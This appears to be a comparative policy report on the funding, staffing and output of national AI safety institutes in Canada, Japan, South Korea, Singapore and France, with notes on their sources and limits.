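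The Canadian contribution goes through CIFAR, so it probably comes out of the C$27 million. A CIFAR headline from February 2026 mentions a commitment of C$1 million to a "global AI safety initiative", which is probably the same money.

The two known amounts total a little over C$2 million, or about 8% of CIFAR's share. Part of the other 92% pays for the ten Catalyst projects, the two networks and the staff scientists. But without grant sizes, outsiders can't check whether CIFAR is on course to spend its C$27 million by the end of the five years.

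### What the National Research Council has done

By 3 December 2025 the institute had started 13 projects under its memorandum of understanding with the council, according to the briefing book from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. They include work on:

- detecting deepfakes
- safe robotic automation
- the risks of autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision
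- benchmarks and other methods for evaluating AI models

The council's work is the closest thing the institute has to an in-house laboratory. Unlike a professor with a grant, a government scientist can take on a question because a minister needs the answer, and can more easily work with sensitive information. But the briefing book doesn't give the cost of the 13 projects or the number of people on them, and a "project" could be anything from a short study to years of work by a team.

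### Has the institute tested any models?

The institute has taken part in tests, mostly as one of several partners. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, it and other members of the Network published test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools. It also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain. Such tests can show whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in other languages. The institute's other main role in the Network has been co-leading research on AI-generated content with Australia.

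There is no public sign that the institute has tested a leading company's model on its own before release. In November 2024 a senior official told Hemmadi that the institute's mandate included testing models, but the government had not yet decided which risks to look for or whether to seek access before release. Two years later, the government seems to expect an international body to do this testing. AI minister Evan Solomon said in September 2026 that a proposed "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board still did not exist in early December, when Solomon called the matter urgent.

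The institute may have an agreement with one developer. In its ministerial note of 2025, the department cites a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, as an example of working with industry on safety research and testing. But in the December briefing book, it describes a memorandum that the government signed with Cohere in August 2025 as a way to explore how AI tools could improve public services. If these are the same document, the agreement may be more about using Cohere's products than testing them.

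The federal government also has money at stake in Cohere. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a review of the 2026 budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, mentions an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the company, 32 times the institute's first budget. An institute inside the innovation department would be in an awkward position if it found a serious flaw in Cohere's models, and outsiders might reasonably doubt a favourable result.

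### The second C$50 million

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", which includes another C$50 million for the institute. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) mentioned only the evaluations in its announcement, which suggests that the government now wants the institute to do more testing.

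The strategy's wording suggests that the C$50 million is new money rather than the 2024 money announced again, although the strategy does not state this directly. The department wrote that Canada "will invest" the C$50 million to "expand" what the institute can do. When the strategy includes an older commitment of the same size, for the government's online job bank, it uses the present tense and names the budget that the money came from. It does not cite Budget 2024 for the institute's money.

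Press coverage also treated the money as new. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, listed it next to C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses and about 70 more research appointments. The C$130 million is for the three national AI institutes, not the safety institute. *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), from the small technology site iPhone in Canada, includes the C$50 million in its tally of the strategy and counts about C$2.86 billion of the C$6.6 billion total as new. Gowling WLG puts the initial investment at C$2.7 billion. The safety institute's share is a little under 2% of either the C$2.86 billion or the C$2.7 billion, about the same as in 2024.

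The government also has not said how many years the second C$50 million covers. The strategy runs for five years, and if the institute's money does too, it averages C$10 million a year, the same as the first C$50 million. Over three years it would average nearly C$17 million, enough for a noticeably larger organisation. The government has not explained how it will divide the money between CIFAR, the National Research Council and the institute's office either. That division matters more than the total. If CIFAR again received 54%, most of the money would go to outside researchers, and the promised evaluations would have to be done by them or funded from the remainder.

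The federal budget of 5 November 2026 would have been the natural place to publish these details, but BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) does not list the institute in its summary of the budget's AI measures. The summary includes an item as small as C$6.2 million, for Canada's membership of an international AI forum, so it would probably have included a new budget line for the institute. There may have been nothing to add to the June commitment.

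The two sums started two years apart, and the second may run well beyond the first, so it would be wrong to combine them into a C$100 million budget until the government publishes a schedule.

On 3 December 2026, Solomon announced a third sum, C$2 million for the institute's cybersecurity research. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the money is for new defences, better protection of AI agents, and tools to understand AI-enabled attacks and detect threats earlier. The announcement came days after an apparent attack on a federal export control system, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. It is unclear whether the C$2 million is extra money or an early part of the second C$50 million, so it should not be added to either of the earlier sums.

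### Do research grants suit Canada?

One argument for funding outside researchers is that Canada already has many good ones. Since 2017, CIFAR has appointed more than 120 researchers to its AI chairs, over 50 of them recruited from abroad. The innovation department's briefing book cites a ranking that puts Canada fifth in the world for highly cited AI publications. It also claims that only Google and a German Max Planck institute have more impact per researcher than the CIFAR chairs. Government departments tend to pick flattering statistics, but few would dispute that Canada is strong in AI research.

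The institute's budget averages C$10 million a year, too little to hire many of these people away from universities, let alone companies. A grant can redirect part of a professor's laboratory, including doctoral students, for much less than a new government team would cost. It also avoids the slow recruitment that has held back the EU AI Office. CIFAR already had the committees and contacts to run a call for proposals, and the institute had ten projects seven months after it opened. Grants also suit subjects such as dialect bias or fabricated evidence in court, which need linguists and lawyers as well as engineers.

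The objection is that a government can't test models with grants alone. To evaluate an advanced model before release, it needs an agreement with the developer, secure computers and a permanent team that can start work within days. Researchers with a grant choose their own questions and publish when they are ready. They usually have no special access to unreleased models, and when the grant ends, their expertise stays at the university.

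Canada's partnership with Britain, renewed in October 2026, shows the same weakness. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes it as combining Canada's strengths in research with Britain's expertise in testing and evaluation. The governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models and on evaluation methods. But they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would do most to build Canadian testing skills.

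Relying on a partner may be a reasonable choice. Hemmadi reported in 2024 that Britain's institute, which has far more staff, had trouble getting access to models that companies had agreed to let it test before release. A small Canadian team might have had even more trouble. AI companies would also rather not repeat the same tests in every country. Melika Carroll of Cohere suggested that governments could recognise each other's assessments, which would save start-ups time and money. She has an interest in lighter testing, but duplicating other countries' tests would also be a poor use of Canada's C$10 million a year.

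The arrangement works only as long as the partner shares what it finds, and Canada still needs people who can judge the results. A foreign institute also has little reason to prioritize some of Canada's concerns, such as how well a model works in Canadian French or how well the federal government's systems would withstand an attack. The National Research Council could do some of this work, since it already works on benchmarks and AI agents, but a count of its projects doesn't show whether it has enough people.

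In September 2026 the government also announced C$150 million for safety research outside the institute, three times either of the institute's two sums. The money is for LawZero, a Montreal organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he pointed to this investment and to planned legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). The investment may well produce valuable research, but LawZero develops AI systems itself, so it cannot replace a public body that tests other developers' models.

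## What resources does Japan's institute have, and what has it produced?

Japan's institute, J-AISI, borrows staff and knowledge from other public bodies, whereas Canada's pays university researchers to do much of its work. J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, three months after the Cabinet decided to double that number "immediately". The government has published two budget figures for it, ¥380 million for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, both from supplementary budgets. So far, J-AISI has mostly written guides, worked on standards and brought companies together. It cannot yet test the most advanced AI models on its own.

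### How a "virtual organization" works

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's funding plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), describes two committees that direct J-AISI's secretariat, which is inside the IT agency IPA. The upper committee is the policy council, made up of bureau chiefs from the 12 ministries and agencies. Below it, a steering committee at the level of division heads, chaired by J-AISI's executive director, discusses the institute's main projects. More ministries are now involved than in an early Cabinet Office plan for the institute, which did not include those for health, agriculture and transport.

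Much of J-AISI's expertise comes from its four partner institutes: AIST (industrial technology), NICT (communications technology), the National Institute of Informatics and RIKEN (a large natural science institute). They do joint research with J-AISI and advise it. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, gives an example. The National Institute of Informatics built datasets to make the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI shared them with other countries under its own name.

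The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) calls itself a "virtual organization" in its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It has to work under several information policies, IT environments and layers of governance, which makes it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". For instance, an engineer at IPA and a researcher at RIKEN might have to follow different rules on who may see the results of a test they ran together. Britain avoided this problem by putting its institute inside a ministry, where it can settle policy and technical questions together.

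The Cabinet Office wrote more bluntly in its draft that J-AISI has not become a command centre for the research institutes and only uses their results. In the consultations that spring, two years after the institute opened, one request was for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly.

One proposed remedy is for the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for J-AISI with the ministries that supervise IPA. That would require a change in the law, and as of April the government had only planned to examine the idea.

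### Has the number of staff doubled?

There was no public sign of the planned expansion of Japan's institute by mid-July 2026. The push for a larger institute began on 19 December 2025, when a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for 60 staff as soon as possible. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain. Four days later, the Cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which promised to roughly double the institute's staff. The Cabinet Office's later roadmap gives the institute until March 2027 to reach 60.

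| Date | Staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 30 | In post, full-time and part-time |
| April 2026 | 31 | In post, including people who also have posts at IPA or RIKEN |
| By March 2027 | 60 | Planned |
| By March 2029 | 100 | Planned |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's goal |

The two counts of people in post are headcounts, so the number of full-time equivalents is lower, perhaps much lower. In *AI-IRS*, a talk on the institute's work, Nimura (2026) introduces himself as J-AISI's chief researcher and technology lead, and also as a member of an AI group at IPA. It is unclear how many of his colleagues also have two jobs.

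J-AISI was recruiting engineers, mainly researchers, to reach 60. To speed things up, in February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend it staff for one or two years, from April if possible and by July at the latest. The provisional list had 13 posts:

- 5 for safety guidelines in fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, and for work on data quality and certification
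- 3 for planning, accounts, personnel and other administration
- 3 for AI security and national security
- 1 for relations with foreign institutes
- 1 for surveys of how people use AI, including improper uses

If the ministries fill all 13 posts and nobody leaves, the institute will have 44 people and need another 16. Secondments add staff quickly, and J-AISI needs people who can manage contracts and talk to ministries. But only three of these posts are for security, and the Cabinet Office expected to fill the list with civil servants at the level of section chief or assistant director, few of whom are likely to be specialists in testing language models. Many will also leave soon after learning the job.

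The government's next statement on the subject was *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). Its section "Leading AI Governance", in a provisional translation dated 14 July, promises to "fundamentally strengthen" J-AISI by recruiting people with technical expertise and building facilities for evaluating AI. The section sets no staff target, deadline or budget, which makes progress harder to check, although the April roadmap's target of 60 may still apply.

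J-AISI also reorganised its secretariat that year. In March 2026 it had six teams, for strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and the use of AI. Its slides dated 1 July show three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The slides do not include a headcount or a reason for the change. A merger makes sense even without new staff, since about 30 people, some of them part-time, would average five to a team if split six ways. The name "evaluation and research" also fits the government's wish for more testing.

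In its annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) blamed its difficulty in hiring on a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, made worse by limits on the terms it can offer under civil service rules. This resembles the complaints about the EU AI Office. The party committee had wanted J-AISI to hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority and to pay them more than civil servants, on flexible annual salaries. The Cabinet Office reproduced this proposal in its April draft but left pay off the list of questions it meant to settle that spring. It did promise to make time at J-AISI useful for a researcher's career, which might attract academics but probably not engineers from AI companies. The July plan mentions better conditions for AI researchers in Japan generally but includes no specific measure for the institute.

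### Where the money comes from

J-AISI does not seem to have its own line in the national budget, mainly because it is part of IPA and its money arrives there along with other funds. For the project in the economy ministry's funding plan, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant. IPA then pays companies to do much of the work.

The figures that the government has published are therefore of different kinds:

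| Budget | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | ¥380 million | J-AISI |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | Strengthening J-AISI, including research at AIST |
| Fiscal 2026, request | ¥680 million | Work on the security of AI agents by J-AISI and related bodies |
| Fiscal 2026, initial | No separate figure | Part of ¥1.1 billion for AI governance, if included at all |
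| Fiscal 2027, request | Not found | |

A supplementary budget adds money to the ordinary budget during the year. J-AISI's funding rose 23-fold, from about $2.5 million to $59 million, at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of about ¥150 to the dollar. The smaller figure probably understates the institute's cost, since some of its staff also had posts at IPA or RIKEN, which may have paid part of their salaries.

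The larger figure, ¥8.8 billion, is not the institute's annual budget either. The economy ministry's project is scheduled to run from January 2026 to March 2027, so most of the money pays for work in the following financial year. Some of it also goes to AIST for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. A companion plan, the economy ministry's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), covers robotics. Even with 60 staff, ¥8.8 billion would be about ¥147 million (almost $1 million) per person, so most of it must be for contracts, computing and research.

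There seems to be no public breakdown of the ¥8.8 billion between these uses. The Cabinet Office's list of AI measures in the same supplementary budget includes the money for strengthening J-AISI in a ¥34.1 billion pool, without specifying the amount. The pool also pays for other projects, such as a study for a test site for "physical AI" (AI in robots and other machines).

The government seems to have moved some of the institute's work from the ordinary budget for fiscal 2026 into the supplementary one. The Cabinet Office had requested ¥680 million for fiscal 2026 to help J-AISI and related bodies make AI agents more secure. But the final budget, summarised in the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, has only ¥1.1 billion for AI governance as a whole. About ¥800 million of this is for research on making generative models transparent and reliable, and about ¥100 million is for studies under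 Japan's AI law. That leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else, although the total excludes programmes whose AI spending the government could not separate out.

The missing work appears in the economy ministry's January 2026 plan, which covers guides and tools for securing AI agents and uses supplementary money. The ministry wrote that it was bringing forward its plans to strengthen J-AISI, and called the institute's existing staff and budget weak. Most of the ¥680 million request probably became part of the much larger supplementary sum.

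One-off money suits a test facility or a dataset better than a permanent engineer, whose salary has to continue after the project ends. The party committee therefore asked for regular operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. According to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*, Takaichi wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets, and the ministry planned to move expenses it would usually seek there into its initial request for fiscal 2027. If J-AISI's expenses are among them, the change could help the institute plan further ahead. The institute's share of the request is not known.

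### Guides, tools and standards

J-AISI's best-known publications are two guides for companies that build or provide AI systems. The first sets out what to check when evaluating a system's safety. The second explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025, J-AISI added material to the evaluation guide on systems that handle images and sound as well as text, and it added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype to the red-teaming guide.

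Companies still had to turn this advice into test questions and data, which takes expertise that many of them lack. So in September 2025 J-AISI released an open-source evaluation tool with ready-made datasets. Companies can run it on their own systems or adapt its code and data. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements, and about 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026.

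In its annual report, the institute presents the tool as its own work. The Cabinet Office describes what is probably the same tool, which automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output. It says that the electronics company NEC and other contractors developed the tool and that J-AISI published it under its own name. Outsourcing is a sensible way for a small body to produce software, but it means that some of the experience of building the tool stayed with the contractors.

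The Japan AI Safety Institute also lists these publications:

- a survey of known attacks on AI systems (March 2025)
- a guidebook on data quality (version 1.01, December 2025)
- a framework for responding to incidents that AI systems cause (January 2026)
- guides for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer (March 2026)

J-AISI and the economy ministry run the study group that updates the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the government's main voluntary guidance on AI. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026.

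Standards work gets less attention but may have longer-lasting effects, because companies and public buyers can write a standard into a contract. J-AISI staff help run the Japanese committees for international AI standards. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42007, will set a framework for checking whether an AI system meets given requirements. Staff also chaired the drafting committees for two Japanese standards, and each committee met six times.

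Since March 2025 J-AISI has also run a working group with industry, in which more than 30 organisations take part. Its subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment choose practical cases and try out safety evaluations on them. A separate project to build Japanese safety benchmarks began in October 2025. Its subcommittees spent the first months on design and sample data.

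This is a long list for about 30 people, even with help from partners and contractors. The effect of the work is harder to judge, because J-AISI reports how many organisations attend its groups, but there do not seem to be figures on how many companies use the guides or the tool, or what they changed as a result.

### Can J-AISI test advanced models?

The tool and the guides help a company examine its own product, but testing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) requires the developer's cooperation, computing power and a specialist team.

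According to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI did not have the staff or equipment for such tests in April 2026. It also did not look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or check whether a model was steering its users' opinions. The Cabinet Office attributed this to a lack of people and money, and concluded that the institute had therefore produced only guides for companies. That conclusion is a little unfair because it overlooks the institute's standards work and industry groups. On frontier models, J-AISI's annual report is consistent with the Cabinet Office's account, since it lists in-house evaluation among the institute's plans. J-AISI has taken part in the Network's tests, but these are joint exercises.

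On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, a leading American AI company that makes the Claude models. They agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on how the technology is developing. The published terms do not include access to models before release.

In an urgent proposal in December 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party called for J-AISI to become a body that the world's AI developers commission to evaluate frontier models before release. J-AISI would at first work with other public bodies and companies, and later do the evaluations itself. Developers would take part voluntarily, and they already have agreements with the British and American institutes, so J-AISI would need to offer something extra, such as better tests in Japanese.

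Under the April roadmap, J-AISI is to build a facility for evaluating AI during fiscal 2026, with help from partners such as IPA and NICT. It would then start testing, and the first candidates include new products from companies that have signed a memorandum. The tests would cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI would begin with language models and move on to AI agents and robots. The July 2026 plan adds evaluations of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks, and a way to feed test results into the ministries' rules and guidelines.

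The institute is supposed to do all this while continuing its existing work. The roadmap also includes industry-specific guides and benchmarks, a certification scheme, an exchange of information on AI incidents, and technical support for government investigations into harms such as deepfakes. One comment in the consultations was that J-AISI should set priorities to match its resources and timetable, which seems right. The Cabinet Office instead described its aim as combining the best of three foreign approaches: British and American in-house testing, the EU's rules, and the research communities of Singapore, Canada and South Korea.

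In-house testing depends more on specialists than any other part of this plan does. The supplementary budget can probably pay for a good test facility by March 2027, but J-AISI will also need specialists to run it, and they are the staff it finds hardest to hire.

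## What resources does South Korea's institute have inside a state laboratory?

The Korean institute is a unit of ETRI, a state laboratory that also has other AI research groups. The institute had 21 staff in the first half of 2025. For that year the government budgeted 7.21 billion won (about $5.5 million) for the institute's running costs and 11.6 billion won (about $8.8 million) for a research programme on AI safety. There seem to be no later totals for staff or money, but in September 2026 only six people at the institute carried out technical evaluations.

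### How many people work there?

A month before the opening, the science ministry presented a plan for three divisions: safety policy, evaluation and technology. Ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other organizations would run the institute at first, and it would hire about 20 more people from 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

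The institute opened with slightly fewer people. At the launch, The Asia Business Daily counted eight employees on loan from ETRI, while ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* gives a total of seven. One count may include someone the other left out.

| Date | Staff | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 7 or 8 | In post | ZDNet Korea; The Asia Business Daily |
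| January 2025 | 18 | Planned | The Asia Business Daily |
| First half of 2025 | 21 | In post | ZDNet Korea |
| End of 2025 | 30 | Planned, research staff | ZDNet Korea |
| No date | About 30 | Planned, final size | The Asia Business Daily |
| September 2026 | 6 | In post, technical evaluators only | Edaily |

The institute grew from seven or eight people to 21 in about half a year, which is quick for a public body. It is unclear whether it then reached 30.

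The last figure in the table comes from Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), which compared the six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. It does not mean that the institute has shrunk, because only one of its three divisions does evaluations, and the count probably leaves out policy researchers, administrators and the people who develop safety technology. If the institute has 30 staff, one in five is an evaluator.

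The British figure of 200 may also be broader than the Korean one, because it may include people who do not test models. Britain's institute had only about 90 technical staff in August 2025, though it may have hired many more since then. The Korean team of six is very small even compared with 90.

Staffing was already a worry on the day the institute opened. The Asia Business Daily described a shortage of people for international work and for thorough support on AI safety, and linked the shortage to the decision to make the institute part of ETRI. The newspaper noted that Britain's institute had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won (about $150,000).

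Two years later, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon raised the complaint in parliament. At an audit hearing on 20 October, he cited the six evaluators and called for more staff, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*. He argued that promoting AI and making it safe were equally important. The article includes the ministry's replies to other lawmakers' complaints, but none to his.

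In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026), an interview held a week before the institute's second anniversary, its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that the institute could not do every safety evaluation itself. Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. He wants specialist companies to take on the separate fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard.

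Outsourcing tests to private companies is a sensible way to make up for a small staff, and South Korea already has companies that test AI products. But the institute's staff still have to judge their work. Private testers also depend on fees from the companies whose products they examine, and the most sensitive tests, such as those for national security, are harder to outsource.

### Running costs and research money

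The 2025 budget seems to be the only itemised one made public, and ZDNet Korea took it from ministry and parliamentary documents. Dollar amounts here use a rate of about 1,320 won to the dollar, as in The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

| Year | Billion won | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.210 | Running costs of the institute |
| 2025 | 11.585 | Research programme on AI safety technology |
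| 2026 | Not found | |
| 2027 | Not found | Part of less than 30 for all the ministry's work on AI safety and trust, if included there |

The two amounts for 2025 add up to 18.8 billion won, or about $14 million. ZDNet Korea treats this sum as the institute's total budget, but that may be an overestimate because a research programme can also pay universities and companies. The article does not say how the money was divided. It is also unclear whether the programme includes any of the US$7.2 million that South Korea pledged at the Network's launch.

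The comparison with Britain depends on which total is used. Britain's institute had £66 million that year, or about 124 billion won, which is 17 times the Korean institute's running costs but less than seven times its running costs and research programme combined. The British institute also had about six times as many staff. With the research programme included, the two had similar funding per employee, roughly 900 million won in Korea and 950 million in Britain. Without it, the Korean figure falls to about 340 million.

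The government's 2027 plan for AI safety and trust, less than 30 billion won, sets a rough ceiling on the institute's funding for that year. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported this figure from science ministry data obtained by the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee. Out of 9.4 trillion won planned for AI, more than 6 trillion was for performance and infrastructure. The headline ratio of 224 to 1 implies that the amount for safety and trust was at least 27 billion.

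The safety and trust money presumably pays for other bodies and programmes as well as the institute. Even if all of it went to the two items in the 2025 budget, they would have grown by no more than 60% in two years. The ministry's total AI spending was to grow by 84% in one year, from 2026 to 2027, according to 이, in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. One programme, which supplies data for developing Korean AI models, was to grow from 30 billion won, about the size of the planned 2027 budget for safety and trust, to 800 billion.

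Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times reported that it included 9.4 trillion won for AI, about as planned, but gave no amount for safety. Lawmakers may have added money for the institute, but any such amount does not seem to be public.

### What does ETRI provide, and what does it limit?

ETRI gave the institute its first employees and a legal employer. The ministry therefore didn't have to create a new public body, and the institute opened only six months after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. It has its own offices on the fourth floor of a research centre in Pangyo.

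Korea AI Safety Institute also recruits through ETRI, and its *AISI Career* page sends applicants to the laboratory's recruitment site. The institute, which has about 30 posts, wants people who can test language models and who know how attackers get around their safeguards. It also welcomes experience of safety in nuclear systems and healthcare. The page does not list pay.

Pay was one of the concerns about ETRI at the launch, but money may not be the main obstacle. Paying all 21 of the institute's staff 200 million won, the reported top salary in Britain, would have cost 4.2 billion won, or 58% of its running costs in 2025, so it could have afforded a few salaries at that level. It is unclear whether ETRI's pay rules would permit them, because the rules that apply to the institute's staff do not seem to be public.

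In June 2024 ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said he wanted a leading scholar as director and hinted at Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the internet company Naver's cloud business. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* linked this ambition to a loosening of the rules for public research institutes, which was supposed to make hiring easier. The job went to Kim, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University.

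The government plans to cover more of the staff costs at its research institutes, including ETRI, which could help the safety institute. In 2026 state grants covered an average of 60.3% of these costs, and the institutes had to find the rest elsewhere, largely from research projects. The planned share is 70.2% in 2027 and 100% by 2030, as 이 reported. A safety institute would benefit more than most, because an evaluator whose salary depends on a three-year project can't easily drop it when a worrying new model appears. These figures are averages, so the institute's own share could be higher or lower.

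The institute's independence is a harder problem. ETRI lists it as one of several units, alongside two AI research laboratories. The science ministry, which funds ETRI, also runs the national project to develop Korean foundation models (large general models that others can build products on), and the institute has evaluated the safety of that project's models. If it found a serious flaw, it would have to report that its own ministry's flagship project was unsafe. There is no public evidence that ETRI or the ministry has interfered with a result, but outsiders would find favourable results easier to trust if the institute published its methods and answered to someone else.

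### What did the AI Basic Act change?

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. Until then the institute had operated under a ministry plan. It now has a basis in law, and the OECD lists it among the bodies that the Act establishes, so a future government would find it harder to close quietly. The Act may not keep the institute in ETRI, though, because it lets the science minister designate an institute, which seems to leave room for a different host.

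The institute's duties changed less, because it was already researching and analysing risks. It supplies evidence, and Kim stressed in his anniversary interview that it neither approves nor stops releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

The institute also has not secured reliable access to models before their release. Kim called this a task for the future and said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test. He hopes to gain access through diplomacy and rule changes. Until then, more staff would help only with models the institute can already access.

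Companies are also under little pressure from the rest of the Act so far. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the government is delaying enforcement for at least a year to avoid confusing businesses. In the first half of 2026 the ministry set up a group of more than 40 experts to review the law and then prepare amendments in the second half of the year. Critics had called the law too vague for industry and too weak on public safety and human rights. Access to models would be an obvious subject for the amendments, but the newspaper's report on the group's launch does not mention it.

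The Act's effect on the institute's funding is unknown. The one itemised budget is for 2025, the year before the law took effect.

### What has the institute done?

On the institute's opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form the Korean AI Safety Consortium. They included the technology companies Naver, Kakao and KT, as well as Seoul National University and the science university KAIST, The Korea Times reported. The members agreed to develop and test frameworks for AI safety, study how South Korea should respond to international rules, and cooperate on technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

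The consortium could give a small institute access to many more researchers than it could employ. It is hard to tell how much the members have contributed, because there seem to be no published figures on the money or staff time they put in.

In its first six months, the institute's 21 newly hired staff did mostly preparatory work. They worked with their American, British and Japanese counterparts on a framework for safety evaluations, and began a "risk map", which ranks the ways AI could cause a national crisis.

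The institute began testing later. By November 2026, Kim said, it had evaluated the models from the national project and taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems to use. It had also worked with a research body in Singapore on how to test AI agents. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited the institute's offices that autumn and described tests of the latest Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents. Staff also demonstrated a platform for evaluating models.

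So the South Korean institute tests models itself, which J-AISI could not yet do with the most advanced models in April 2026. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the South Korean institute has no guaranteed access and has probably examined most foreign models after release, when any user can reach them. Kim's list also omits what the tests found and whether a developer changed anything as a result.

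Domestic tests can check a model's safety in Korean, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do. Kim pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad is not enough. By the launch, South Korea had agreed to study this problem with Japan and Singapore. The institute also wants other countries to accept its results, which would spare Korean companies from repeating similar tests in each market.

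Agents take more time and computing power to test than chatbots do. An evaluator can put a fixed list of questions to a chatbot, but has to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the agent might look for a weakness, enter a system and try to reach a target. Such tests also need many repeated runs, and Edaily reported that the institute had far less computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The institute has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could also use.

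The institute also advises companies. In February 2026 it held a three-day workshop on AI security with RAND and MITRE, two American research organisations. About 60 people from 17 companies and four public bodies attended, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조*. The programme included individual sessions in which the American experts would review a company's system and suggest what to fix first. The US State Department sponsored the event, so the institute did not have to pay for all of it.

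Kim's next priority is involving the public. On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It also plans a website, possibly from early 2027, where anyone can report harm and get information or a referral to the responsible authority. Both projects could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but they also give a small staff more cases to check.

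## What do Singapore and France spend on institutes formed from existing bodies?

South Korea's institute hired new staff within an existing laboratory, while Singapore and France mostly gave the work to existing bodies. Neither Singapore nor France seems to publish a budget or a staff count for its institute. The figure usually given for Singapore, S$50 million, is a grant to the Digital Trust Centre that began almost 20 months before the centre became the safety institute. France set aside €36 million for INESIA but had not committed or paid any of it by 30 June 2025.

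### Singapore's S$50 million

The grant comes from IMDA, the media and telecommunications authority, and from the National Research Foundation, a government funder of research. According to the Digital Trust Centre, it started on 1 October 2022 and pays for the centre's work in general:

- research on "trust technologies" at universities and research institutes
- products that academics and companies develop together
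- a sandbox in which businesses can try out ways to share data
- training for 100 researchers and developers

Trust technologies are tools that make it safer to share data or rely on a digital service. Some of the centre's research helps organisations learn from sensitive data without exposing it. For example, two hospitals could compare treatments without sharing patient records. Other projects deal with digital identity or computing across several systems. AI appears explicitly only in the research on assessing digital products, with fairness as the example.

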